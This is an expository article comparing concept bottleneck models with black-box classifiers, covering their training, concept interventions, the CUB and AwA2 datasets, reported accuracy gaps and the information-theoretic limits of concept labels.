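# Why black-box classifiers can beat concept bottleneck models: the accuracy gap, shortcuts and non-robust features

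## Concept bottleneck models, black-box classifiers and the two datasets

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) classifies an image in two steps. Given a photograph of a Kentucky Warbler, for example, it first estimates a list of attributes that a birdwatcher would recognise, such as a yellow breast, yellow belly and black bill, and then predicts the species from that list alone. It is called a bottleneck model because everything it uses about the image has to pass through a narrow layer of named concepts. A black-box model predicts the species directly from the pixels, and nothing inside it need correspond to a breast or a bill.

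Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the method its name and present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Plain CBMs are often less accurate than black-box models, as Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, even though both can start from the same image network and the same photographs. This may be because the list of concepts leaves out something that separates two species, or because the CBM gets the concepts wrong. The black box may also use signals that no birdwatcher would give as a reason, such as shortcuts or non-robust features. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change, as blue sky would if every robin in the training photographs had the sky behind it. A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary photographs, but a tiny change to the pixels can reverse its link to the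 label.

### The architecture and its training

Write $x$ for the image, $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ for its $k$ concept labels and $y$ for its class. A CBM is then two functions in a row:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

Here $g$ maps the image to $k$ concept predictions, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and $f$ maps those predictions to a class. (Some later papers, including *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025), swap the two letters.) Label accuracy, which Koh and colleagues call task accuracy, is the share of test images whose class the model predicts correctly. Concept accuracy is the share of image-concept pairs that it predicts correctly.

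Almost any image network can become a CBM. The designer resizes one of its layers to $k$ units, one per concept, and adds a training penalty for the difference between each unit's output and its concept's label. For birds, Koh and colleagues used Inception-v3 as the backbone, the image network that supplies the features. It was pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs, and they trained it further on the birds. Their $f$ was a single linear layer from 112 concepts to 200 species. Each species' score is therefore a weighted sum of the 112 concept scores, and $f$ has 22,400 weights plus a constant for each species.

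Training uses two kinds of loss, which grow as predictions get worse. $L_Y$ compares the predicted class with the true one, and $L_{C_j}$ compares the prediction for concept $j$ with its label. Koh and colleagues combined these losses in three ways, with $i$ indexing the training images.

In independent training, the two functions never meet until the model is finished:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}); y^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}); c_j^{(i)}\big)$$

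So $f$ learns from the true concept labels, but at test time it receives $g$'s imperfect predictions.

Sequential training removes that mismatch. It learns $\hat{g}$ exactly as above, freezes it, and then fits $f$ to the predictions:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)})); y^{(i)}\big)$$

If $\hat{g}$ is unreliable about, say, leg colour, $f$ can learn to give leg colour less weight.

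Joint training fits both functions at once:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})); y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}); c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

Joint training also lets the concept predictions shift to suit the class, to a degree set by the weight $\lambda$ on the concept losses. As $\lambda$ grows toward infinity, the result approaches the sequential model, and as it shrinks to zero, the concept labels stop affecting training. For the bird dataset, Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.01$, which gave the best label accuracy among the settings that kept concept accuracy high on held-out images. Because the formula adds 112 concept losses to one class loss, this small weight favors the class loss less than it appears to.

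The models also differ in the form of the concepts given to $f$. An independent model trains $f$ on yes-or-no concept labels. In the sequential and joint bird models, $f$ takes the graded raw scores (logits) that $g$ produces before any conversion to probabilities.

The black-box control, which Koh and colleagues call the standard model, is the same network, including the layer of 112 units. Its training drops the concept term from the joint formula and minimises $L_Y$ alone, so those units can represent anything. Koh and colleagues also trained a version without the narrow layer, and its accuracy was nearly the same. Squeezing the image through 112 numbers therefore barely reduces accuracy, and any accuracy a CBM loses comes from requiring those numbers to stand for particular concepts.

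### Interventions

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with a corrected one and recomputes the class prediction. If $g$ scores the warbler's breast as grey and $f$ therefore predicts the wrong species, a birdwatcher can change the breast to yellow, and $f$ will make a new prediction from the corrected concepts. Changing a concept value can also produce explanations such as "had the breast been grey, the model would have predicted a different species". These explanations describe the effect of changing the value inside the model, not the effect of changing the bird's actual colour.

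This is the main reason to accept lower label accuracy. Many people who could not name a bird's species can see the colour of its wing. The case is stronger in medicine. *Concept Bottleneck Models* uses the running example of a radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur on an x-ray is an image artefact, and overrules that one finding while keeping the rest of the model's output. Koh and colleagues tested this kind of correction on knee x-rays, using a model that graded osteoarthritis on a four-level scale from ten clinical concepts. Correcting just two concepts reduced the root mean square error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. With a person's corrections, a model that was initially less accurate than a black box can therefore become more accurate than it.

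The procedure is more awkward on the bird dataset. Because $f$ takes raw scores, no number obviously means "yes", so Koh and colleagues set a present concept to the 95th percentile of its training scores and an absent one to the 5th. They corrected related concepts together, assuming that a person asked about the wing would simply give its colour, and they took care not to mark parts hidden in the photograph as present. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups of corrections, which were made in random order and were often irrelevant to the bird in question. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, not from birdwatchers, so the experiment assumes that experts never err and that every bird matches the standard description of its species. Koh and colleagues themselves call the results optimistic.

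Other ways of using concepts do not offer the same control. A network can predict concepts as a side task while it classifies the image directly, but the class prediction does not depend on those concepts, so editing them does not change it. Another option is to fit a probe, a simple classifier that predicts each concept from the internal activations of a trained black-box model. On the bird dataset, linear probes were wrong on about 9% of image-concept pairs, against about 3% for the CBMs. The probes were only slightly better than a program that always answers "absent", which would be wrong about 10% of the time because only about one concept in ten is present in a typical bird. Even with an accurate probe, it would be unclear how to change one concept inside the network without disturbing the others.

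Interventions work only as long as the concept scores measure the concepts they are named after. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on the x-rays with $\lambda$ as low as 0.01, feeding it the true concept values made its predictions slightly worse. Lowering $\lambda$ to gain label accuracy may therefore sacrifice the ability to correct predictions through the concepts, which is what made a CBM worth using.

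### CUB: birds with labels from photographs

Most of the evidence on the accuracy gap comes from the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species from the photo-sharing site Flickr, about 60 for most species. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, removed unsuitable images. The task is deliberately hard, since some species, such as pelicans and sparrows, share little beyond the basic body plan, while some pairs of sparrow species are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers.

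The 312 yes-or-no attributes come from an online tool for identifying birds. They fall into 28 groups, most of them about the colour, pattern or shape of one body part. The belly colour group, for example, has 15 attributes. For each photograph, workers answered one question per group and marked where 15 body parts were and whether each was visible.

These are instance-level concept labels, so two photographs of the same species can have different labels. They are also noisy, because each attribute label came from a single worker with no expertise in birds, although five workers located the parts in each image. Where one worker saw a red belly, another chose "rufous", a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are labelled "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label. They then dropped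 every attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112.

The vote produces class-level concept labels, so every image of a species gets the same labels regardless of what is visible. A crow with its wings behind a branch is still labelled black-winged, and males and females of a species share one description even where their plumage differs. Koh and colleagues regard this as mostly harmless on CUB, but it affects what a model can learn about the class from the concepts. Later work largely kept this choice. Xu and colleagues, for instance, use 112 attributes and the same training and test split.

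### AwA2: animals with labels from a table

Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) is larger than CUB, and its classes are coarser. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), an evaluation study, introduced it to replace an older dataset that had the same 50 animal classes but whose images were not publicly available. The study describes 37,322 photographs from Flickr, Wikipedia and other public sources, with an average of 746 per class and a range from 100 for moles to 1,645 for horses. Telling a zebra from a dolphin is much easier than telling two sparrows apart, so the attributes don't need to capture as much detail as they do on CUB.

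According to ISTA (2017), the Austrian research institute that hosts the dataset, the concept labels come from a table that the psychologist Daniel Osherson and colleagues published in 1991. That was some 25 years before anyone gathered these photographs, so nobody looked at them to produce the labels. The table has one row per animal and 85 numbers per row. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) built the original dataset around it in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, and they describe the numbers as a record of how strongly people associate each attribute with each animal. The dataset also includes a yes-or-no version of the table, and Xu and colleagues use all 85 attributes as concepts.

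AwA2's labels are thus class-level from the start. CUB's class-level labels summarise what workers reported about photographs of a species, whereas AwA2's record what people believe about the animal in general. A photograph of a zebra's head therefore has the same 85 values as one of a whole herd.

A backbone pretrained on ImageNet may have an advantage on both datasets. Caltech (2011) warns that CUB's test photographs may overlap with the images used to train an ImageNet network. Some AwA2 classes, including leopards and hippopotamuses, are also ImageNet categories, and *Zero-Shot Learning* found higher accuracy on such classes in the older version of the dataset. A CBM and a black box that share a backbone share this advantage, so it probably inflates both scores more than it distorts the difference between them.

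### Where the idea of a trade-off came from

Models that predict attributes first are older than the term "concept bottleneck". In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 separate classifiers for describable traits such as age, hair colour or the presence of glasses. A final classifier then compared the trait scores of two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person. On the standard test set at the time, their attribute classifiers cut the error rate by almost 24% relative to the best earlier method.

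In the same paper, Kumar and colleagues supposed that many visual cues to identity cannot be put concisely into words, so they added "simile" classifiers, which score how closely a region of a face, such as the mouth or the eyes, resembles that of a particular reference person. These did slightly better than the attributes, and the two together cut the error by almost 32%. Likeness to a particular stranger's mouth is a legitimate cue for recognising someone, but a model confined to named attributes cannot use it because it has no name.

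Lampert and colleagues instead wanted to recognise animals for which they had no training photographs. This is possible if a program has learned attributes from other animals and has a description of the new one, but a network that maps images directly to classes needs examples of each class to learn from.

In ordinary classification, with many labelled images per class, neural networks trained end to end soon overtook attribute-based systems. Koh and colleagues trace the belief in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability to this shift, and note that attribute-based methods were later used more where training examples were scarce. The shift is weak evidence about bottlenecks because the networks not only removed the attribute step but also learned their own features from the pixels, whereas the attribute classifiers of Kumar and colleagues used hand-designed measurements of colour,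 edges and gradients. The older systems could have lost for that reason alone. Isolating the concepts' effect on accuracy requires comparing a CBM and a black box that have the same backbone and training images, and differ only in whether the concept labels enter the loss.

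## How large the accuracy gap is

Koh and colleagues ran such a comparison on CUB in 2020, with Inception-v3 as the backbone of every model. Their black box misclassified 17.5% of the test photographs, the joint CBM 19.9%, the independent CBM 24.0% and the sequential CBM 24.3%. The accuracy gap, which is the black box's label accuracy minus the concept model's, was therefore 2.4 percentage points for joint training, 6.5 for independent training and 6.8 for sequential training.

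The table below covers all six of their models on the birds and the knee x-rays. Lower is better in both columns. Each ± is two standard deviations across training runs that differ only in random seed.

| Model | CUB: share of birds misclassified | Knee x-rays: root mean square error, in grades |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 24.0% ± 1.2 | 0.435 ± 0.024 |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% ± 0.6 | 0.418 ± 0.004 |
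| Joint CBM | 19.9% ± 0.6 | 0.418 ± 0.004 |
| Black box | 17.5% ± 0.8 | 0.441 ± 0.006 |
| Black box without the narrow layer | 17.3% ± 0.3 | 0.443 ± 0.008 |
| Multitask network | 16.2% ± 0.2 | 0.425 ± 0.010 |

Koh and colleagues call the CBMs "comparable" to the black box, which is generous to two of the three on CUB. Per 1,000 photographs, the joint model makes 24 more mistakes than the black box, and the independent model makes 65 more, an increase of 37%. Even the joint model's gap is larger than the variation between seeds, so it is probably real.

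The last two rows are controls that help identify the source of the loss. Removing the 112-unit layer lowered the black box's error by only 0.2 points, which is within the noise, so the layer's narrowness does not explain the loss.

The multitask network, which predicts the concepts only as a side task, had the lowest error. It should have done no better than the black box if the concept labels were too noisy to learn from, or if learning attributes interfered with learning species. Unlike a CBM, it can predict the class from anything in the image, including things that no concept describes. The CBM's loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from making the class depend on the concept predictions alone.

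A CBM can also be compared with the multitask network, which gets the same concept labels as the CBM, while the black box gets none. Measured against the multitask network, the gap grows to 3.7 points for the joint model and 7.8 for the independent one. This is arguably the better estimate of how much the bottleneck itself reduces accuracy. However, Koh and colleagues also tuned the weight of the multitask network's concept loss, a setting the black box lacks, and this tuning may explain part of the multitask network's lead.

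### Knee x-rays, where the concept models did better

On the x-rays, the sequential and joint CBMs had an error of 0.418 of a grade, against 0.441 for the black box. The improvement is only about 5%, but it is well outside the variation between seeds. The CBMs also needed less data, and the sequential model matched the fully trained black box with about a quarter of the training set. Koh and colleagues found no similar reduction on CUB, where the joint model was only slightly ahead of the black box when there were few training photographs.

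They sketch a reason why a bottleneck can help, using a simple case in which every relationship is linear. The input has $d$ measurements, the $k$ concepts depend on the input with noise of variance $\sigma_C^2$, and the target depends on the concepts with noise of variance $\sigma_Y^2$. Excess error is the error beyond that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples grows, the two models' excess errors satisfy

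$$\frac{\text{excess error of the independent CBM}}{\text{excess error of the black box}} \le 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right) \cdot \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2}$$

Suppose 10 concepts summarise 100 measurements and the target is four times as noisy as the concepts. The right-hand side is then $1 - (1 - 0.1) \times 4/5 = 0.28$, so the CBM has at most 28% of the black box's excess error. The CBM does better because it fits only 10 weights to the noisy target, while the black box fits 100.

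The bound never exceeds 1 as long as there are no more concepts than measurements, so in this setting the CBM cannot do worse than the black-box model. But the setting assumes that the concepts contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the target. That is roughly true for the knee data, because radiologists use the same clinical findings to assign the grade. It is not guaranteed for the bird data, which describes 200 species with 112 attributes.

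Preparing the x-ray data also brought the task closer to this assumption. For patients whose knees never reached grade 2, the study that collected the x-rays did not assess most of the concepts, and Koh and colleagues followed earlier researchers in filling in zeros. The concepts then could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so Koh and colleagues merged the two, reducing the original five grades to four. The merge was sensible, but it removed a distinction that a black box might have learned from the image and that a CBM could not have learned from its concepts. The x-ray result shows that a CBM can match or beat a black box when the concepts nearly define the answer, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks where they don't.

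### One backbone on three datasets

In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared several concept models with a black box on CUB, AwA2 and the celebrity-face dataset CelebA, using a ResNet101 backbone throughout. For CelebA, which has about 200,000 photographs, they used eight facial attributes as concepts and sorted the faces into 256 classes.

Two of the concept models constrain the class prediction less than a plain CBM does. A concept embedding model (CEM) gives the class predictor a vector for each concept, which carries more information about the image than a single score. Xu and colleagues' own energy-based model scores how well an image, a set of concepts and a class fit together, and one of its branches compares the image with the class directly. In the table below, the number in brackets is the gap in percentage points, calculated from Xu and colleagues' accuracies. A negative gap means the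 concept model was more accurate than the black box.

| Model | CUB | AwA2 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 82.6% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| CBM | 75.9% (6.7) | 90.7% (2.2) | 24.6% (4.5) |
| CEM | 79.6% (3.0) | 90.8% (2.1) | 33.0% (−3.9) |
| Energy-based model | 81.2% (1.4) | 91.2% (1.7) | 34.3% (−5.2) |

The CUB column agrees well with the 2020 results. Koh and colleagues' black box reached 82.5%, and their independent and sequential models trailed it by about as much as the CBM does here. Two research groups using different backbones therefore found that a plain CBM can score six or seven points below a black box on CUB, although joint training did much better in the earlier study.

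The smaller gaps are harder to interpret. The energy-based model's accuracy on CUB had a standard deviation of 0.6 points over five runs, and Xu and colleagues report no spread for the black box, so retraining both models could noticeably change a gap of 1.4 points. On AwA2, the CBM and the CEM are only 0.1 points apart, which is less than the variation between runs, so neither is clearly better there. Other concept models did much worse. A post-hoc CBM, which adds the concepts to an already trained network, reached 63.5% on CUB, 19.1 points below the black box.

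On CelebA, the CEM and the energy-based model beat the black box by 3.9 and 5.2 points, respectively. The likely reason, which the multitask network's results also suggest, is that the backbone learns something useful from concept labels that it does not learn from class labels alone. The plain CBM was trained on the same concept labels but scored 4.5 points below the black box, so the benefit appeared only in models that learn from the concepts without basing the whole decision on a single score per concept. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

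A black box's accuracy is not an upper limit for concept-based models, although researchers often treat it as one. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes its black box as the highest class accuracy that a CBM can achieve, and De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, include theirs as an upper bound. But in one of De Santis and colleagues' tests, where models had to give the result of an arithmetic operation shown between two handwritten digits, the black box was off by 2.1 on average and the CEM by 1.8.

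They also tested the models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten everyday categories, using automatically generated concept labels instead of human ones. The CEM and the black box were nearly tied, at 87.7% and 87.6%. A single linear predictor on top of the concepts, as in a plain CBM, reached 81.5%. That is 6.1 points below the black box, which is close to the gap on CUB even though the images, classes and concepts are different.

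### Why figures from different papers cannot be subtracted

Comparing the best black-box accuracy from one paper with the best CBM accuracy from another is misleading, because black-box results on the same dataset vary between papers. Xu and colleagues' black box reached 82.6% on CUB and 92.9% on AwA2. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, the black box reached 91.9% on CUB and 89.3% on AwA2, averaged over five runs. Even the dataset with the higher accuracy differs between the two papers.

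Subtracting the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' CBM from that of the newer black box would give a gap of 16.0 points on CUB, more than twice the gap they measured. On AwA2, the same subtraction gives −1.4 points, which would mean the CBM was more accurate. Neither result is a valid measure of the gap, because the two models come from different papers. On CUB, black-box accuracy differs by 9.3 points between the papers, which is more than the gap Xu and colleagues measured.

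Reported accuracies for concept models vary in the same way. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists a standard sequential CBM at 69.9% on CUB and an independent one at 70.4%. Koh and colleagues reported 75.7% and 76.0% for models with the same names. Comparing the newer CBM results with the older black box makes the gap look nearly twice as large.

Several choices that summary tables rarely report can produce such differences, the most obvious being the backbone. De Santis and colleagues used DINOv2, a newer pretrained image network, and kept it frozen, so training did not change the image features. Their black box was a small network with one hidden layer on top of those features. A gap measured this way is the accuracy lost by predicting through concepts instead of directly from fixed image features. Koh and colleagues trained the backbone further on the bird images, so training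 their black box could also change the features it extracted.

Newer backbone features also coincide with fewer concept errors on AwA2 but not on CUB. On AwA2, De Santis and colleagues' concept models, which use the newer features, predicted about 99.5% of image-concept pairs correctly, compared with 97.9% for Xu and colleagues' older CBM. On CUB, De Santis and colleagues' models got between 94.3% and 96.5% right, compared with 96.4% for the older CBM. The difference between the CUB gap and the AwA2 gap may therefore depend on which backbone the researchers chose.

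Reported accuracy also depends on how the images are split into training and test sets. De Santis and colleagues split AwA2 at random, with 60% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, while Xu and colleagues do not say how they split it. CUB has an official test set, but not everyone has used it. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* reran an earlier method, Sparse CBM, on the official split because the original random split could let test images influence the choice of model. Sparse CBM reached only 53.8% on the official split.

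### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires both models to use the same training and test images and the same backbone, with the same pretraining and the same freedom to change during training. Two backbones with the same name can still be trained differently. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), the black box for CUB is a ResNet50 fine-tuned on the bird images for 90 epochs (passes through the training images), while the concept model uses a ResNet50 with ImageNet pretraining only. A difference in accuracy between them would therefore mix the effect of the concepts with the effect of fine-tuning.

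The image crop should match as well. That paper shrinks each photograph until its shorter side is 224 pixels and then crops the central square, whereas Koh and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used 299 by 299 images, which have almost 80% more pixels. The difference probably matters more for CUB than for AwA2, because two sparrows may differ only in a few streaks on the breast, while a zebra is recognisable even in a small image.

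Equal tuning effort is harder to arrange. Koh and colleagues tried up to 16 combinations of learning rate, learning-rate schedule and regularisation strength for each bird model. They chose the best combination using a held-out fifth of the official training images, then retrained the model on all of them. A group that skips the retraining trains its models on a fifth fewer images. Xu and colleagues list a single learning rate, which may suit one design better than another. The joint CBM also has a concept weight $\lambda$ to tune, and each value a researcher tries is another chance to find a good model.

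Both models should be trained with several seeds. In Koh and colleagues' table, two standard deviations came to 0.8 points for the black box and 1.2 for the independent CBM, so a one-point gap between two single runs would be very weak evidence of a real difference. The comparison should also exclude results copied from other papers. Xu and colleagues took the CUB and AwA2 accuracies for one rival, the probabilistic CBM, from that model's own paper, so its 71.8% on CUB does not show how far it would trail their black box under equal conditions.

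A comparison should also include a multitask network, which is trained on the same concept labels but has no bottleneck, to separate the effect of the labels from that of the bottleneck. The extra labels may explain a concept model's lead over the black box, or they may offset accuracy lost to the bottleneck when the two models tie.

Even a carefully controlled gap measures only accuracy. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, warn against reading too much into differences in CUB accuracy, partly because the concept annotations are so noisy. They also point out that high accuracy doesn't show whether a model predicted the species from its concept scores. The CEM's gap on CUB is less than half the plain CBM's, but this alone doesn't show that the CEM uses the concepts better.

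### Why the gap is smaller on AwA2

In Xu and colleagues' results, the plain CBM trails the black box by 6.7 percentage points on CUB but only 2.2 on AwA2. The gap is smaller on AwA2 partly because the black box misclassifies only 7.1% of its images, compared with 17.4% on CUB, which leaves fewer difficult images on which two models could differ. Relative to the black box's errors, the gaps are much more alike, with the CBM making about 39% more mistakes on CUB and 31% more on AwA2. By this measure, the other two models have a larger gap on AwA2. The CEM makes 17% more mistakes than the black box on CUB and 30% more on AwA2, while the energy-based model makes 8% and 24% more. Whether AwA2 has the smaller gap therefore depends on the model and on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or relative to the black box's errors.

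Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference in points. The most natural conjecture is that AwA2's classes are coarser, so its attribute list is less likely to leave out the one detail that separates two classes.

Another conjecture is that the class predictor receives more accurate concept lists on AwA2 than on CUB. Overall concept accuracy is the share of images for which a model gets every concept right. Xu and colleagues' CBM reached 80.3% on the animal photographs of AwA2 but only 36.4% on the bird photographs of CUB, so on CUB the class predictor usually works from a list with at least one error. The effect of this difference on the accuracy gap has not been measured. The energy-based model raised overall concept accuracy on CUB to 71.3% and also classified more birds correctly, which seems to support the conjecture. Without its direct branch from image to class, however, it classified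 only 72.6% of the birds correctly, fewer than the plain CBM, even though it got every concept right for 68.0% of them. More accurate lists are therefore evidently not enough on their own to improve classification.

AwA2's attributes may also help explain the small gap. Some, such as "fierce" and "solitary", are hard to see in a photograph of a single animal. But every photograph of a species has the same attribute labels, so a model can still predict them well by first recognising the species. To the extent that this happens, the concept predictor is already doing the same task as the black box, so the gap should be small.

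The number of photographs is a less likely explanation. AwA2 has about twelve times as many per class as CUB, but on CUB the joint model did best relative to the black box when there were few training images. If that pattern held on AwA2, the extra photographs would widen the gap.

Because the two datasets differ in all these ways at once, comparing them cannot show which difference matters. A more informative experiment would keep CUB's photographs but merge its species into broader groups, such as all sparrows or all warblers. If the gap on AwA2 is small because its classes are coarse, the gap on CUB should shrink as the groups get broader, even when measured as a proportion of the black box's errors.

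## What the concept labels can and cannot tell about the class

A black box may beat a CBM without relying on shortcuts, because the photograph may show something about the species that the list of concepts leaves out. A birdwatcher would accept this as evidence. The problem is usually called concept incompleteness, meaning that the concept set lacks some of the information needed to tell the classes apart. How much of the accuracy gap it can explain depends on whether the concept labels describe the species or the individual photograph.

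### Why a bottleneck can only lose information

The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ measures, in bits, how much seeing the image $X$ reduces uncertainty about the class $Y$ on average. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely classes, and 200 equally common species take $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits. A CBM computes its concept scores $\hat{C}$ from the image alone and its prediction $\hat{Y}$ from those scores alone. For any chain of this kind, a basic result of information theory called the data-processing inequality holds:

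$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) \le I(Y;\hat{C}) \le I(Y;X)$$

The prediction therefore cannot use more information about the species than the concept scores hold, and the scores cannot hold more than the photograph. The right-hand half takes one line to prove. The information that the image and the scores jointly give about the class can be split up in two ways:

$$I(Y;X) + I(Y;\hat{C} \mid X) = I(Y;\hat{C}) + I(Y;X \mid \hat{C})$$

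The second term on the left is zero because the scores are computed from the photograph and so add no information to it. The loss at the bottleneck is therefore $I(Y;X \mid \hat{C})$, the information the photograph adds about the species once the scores are known. This loss is never negative, and the bottleneck is harmless only when the loss is zero.

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) defines completeness similarly, but uses the true concepts $C$ instead of the predicted scores. A concept set is complete if $I(X;Y) \le I(C;Y)$, meaning that the concepts contain at least as much information about the class as the image does.

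The inequality limits the information available, not how much of it a trained network uses. A black box trained on a few thousand photographs extracts only part of the information in them, so a CBM can still be more accurate, as on the knee x-rays. The inequality also applies to the concept scores $\hat{C}$, not to the concepts themselves. Because the scores are computed from the image and not from the true labels, they can hold more information about the species than those labels do, which is called leakage. For example, a "yellow breast" score might be slightly higher for one yellow-breasted species than for another.

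### Two species with the same attributes

Suppose two equally common brown songbirds share every attribute on the list, including the streaked breast, the bill shape and the wing colour. One has a longer tail in proportion to its body, but no attribute records that proportion. Suppose also that judging it from a photograph gives the right species 90% of the time. Telling the two apart takes 1 bit, of which this judgement supplies

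$$1 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 + 0.9 \log_2 0.9 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

The listed attributes don't help tell these birds apart, so a CBM whose scores reflect only those attributes would name 50% of them correctly, however well it is trained. A black box could name 90% correctly.

In a dataset of 200 equally common species, this pair makes up 1% of the photographs, so the drop from 90% to 50% lowers overall accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Six such pairs would produce the 2.4-point gap that Koh and colleagues measured on CUB between the joint CBM and the black box, and about 17 would produce the 6.8-point gap for their sequential model. These counts are not implausible, because the dataset has so many similar sparrows.

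Knee grades 0 and 1, before Koh and colleagues merged them, were a real case of this kind.

### Why class-level labels make the list complete on paper

The standard CUB labels rule out such pairs. Koh and colleagues use a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same 112 labels, and Saralajew and colleagues point out that each species' set of labels is unique. Anyone who knew all 112 labels for a photograph could therefore look up the species. This means $I(C;Y)$ equals the full 7.6 bits, the most information any photograph can contain about the species, so the concept set is complete by the definition above.

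Even the single linear layer that Koh and colleagues use as $f$ is flexible enough to perform the lookup. Write $v_s$ for the 112 labels of species $s$, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The number of labels on which a list of yes-or-no concepts $c$ differs from those of species $s$ is

$$\lVert c - v_s \rVert^2 = \lVert c \rVert^2 - 2\, v_s \cdot c + \lVert v_s \rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every species, so the best match is the species with the highest value of $2\, v_s \cdot c - \lVert v_s \rVert^2$. A linear layer can compute this value because it is a weighted sum of the concepts plus a constant. With class-level labels, a well-fitted $f$ can therefore identify the species whenever $g$ gets every concept right.

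This completeness is partly an effect of the vote. Suppose workers recorded a buff belly in 52% of the photographs of one species and 48% of the photographs of another. After the vote, every bird of the first species is labeled as having a buff belly, and no bird of the second is. The labels now separate the two species perfectly, even though the bellies in the photographs barely differ.

To predict that label, a network has to find something else that distinguishes the species, such as the proportions of the tail. More generally, as Saralajew and colleagues note, a model that recognises the species by any means can fill in all 112 labels from a lookup table and reach 100% concept accuracy without examining a single attribute. Class-level labels therefore identify the species whether or not the photograph shows the attributes they describe.

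### Whether the same holds for AwA2

The same argument applies to AwA2 if all 50 rows in the yes-or-no version of its attribute table differ. Six well-chosen attributes could distinguish 50 animals, because they allow 64 combinations. The table has 85 attributes, so identical rows are unlikely but possible.

The accuracy of concept models provides indirect evidence about whether any two classes have identical attribute rows. De Santis and colleagues trained a CBM with a single linear predictor on all 85 attributes, and it classified 97.6% of the test images correctly, the same share as their black box. Two average-sized classes with identical rows would make up 4% of the images, and choosing between them at random would lower accuracy by about 2 points. Most of the CBM's 2.4% error would then have to come from that one pair.

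Two common animals are therefore unlikely to share a row, although two rare ones might. Leakage could also have separated two animals with identical labels. The table is probably complete or close to it, but accuracy alone cannot prove this.

### How well the labels describe a single photograph

Even a complete set of class-level labels may not fit the individual images. Saralajew and colleagues compared CUB's class-level labels with the original per-image labels for the same 112 attributes and found that they agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs, so in a typical photograph about 20 of the 112 labels differ from what the worker recorded. This agreement is weaker than it sounds because most attributes are absent from most birds, so two unrelated sets of labels would also agree often.

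Worker uncertainty explains little of the mismatch. Workers rated their certainty in each label from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definite). When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the labels with the highest rating, agreement rose to just 84%, although this discarded about 45% of the pairs.

Hidden body parts cause some of the disagreement. The majority vote causes more by erasing differences such as those between males and females. A single worker labeled each image, and some of these labels are plainly wrong. For one photograph that shows only a bird's head, the worker recorded attributes of its body and tail.

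In 64–65% of the disagreements, the worker recorded an attribute that the class-level label marks as absent. Hidden parts should usually cause the opposite disagreement, because the worker misses an attribute that the class-level label includes. This suggests that the vote and the workers' inconsistent choices together cause more of the mismatch than hidden parts do, unless workers often guessed at what they could not see. Saralajew and colleagues do consider visibility a main cause, and they found lower agreement for attributes that are hard to see, such as those of the tail.

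A model that reproduced the workers' labels perfectly would reach only about 82% concept accuracy against the class-level labels, whereas CBMs on CUB typically score around 95% or more. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score far above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species, including attributes the image does not show.

This probably goes a little too far. Part of the disagreement is the workers' own error, which an accurate model need not reproduce. Where workers disagree over red and rufous, a network trained on many photographs can learn to give the more common description, as the vote did, without recognising the species.

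One of their results fits this reading. They trained a CBM on the per-image labels, and its predictions matched 80% of those labels but 84% of the voted, class-level ones. Averaging out the workers' errors could produce this difference, but so could recognising the species, and the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Why 37.5% is a reference level and not a ceiling

Saralajew and colleagues also measured how well the per-image labels predict the species. They gave classifiers only the 112 true labels that the worker recorded for each photograph, without the image. They tried logistic regression, a neural network with two layers of 256 units, and gradient-boosted decision trees. The neural network did best, classifying 37.5% of test birds correctly. Random guessing would get 0.5%, so the labels are informative, but 37.5% is less than half of what Koh and colleagues' black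 box achieved from the photographs.

The choice of classifier does not seem to be the main limit on accuracy, because the neural network and the trees were only slightly better than logistic regression. Keeping only the labels with the highest certainty rating lowered accuracy considerably, because the lost information outweighed the gain in reliability.

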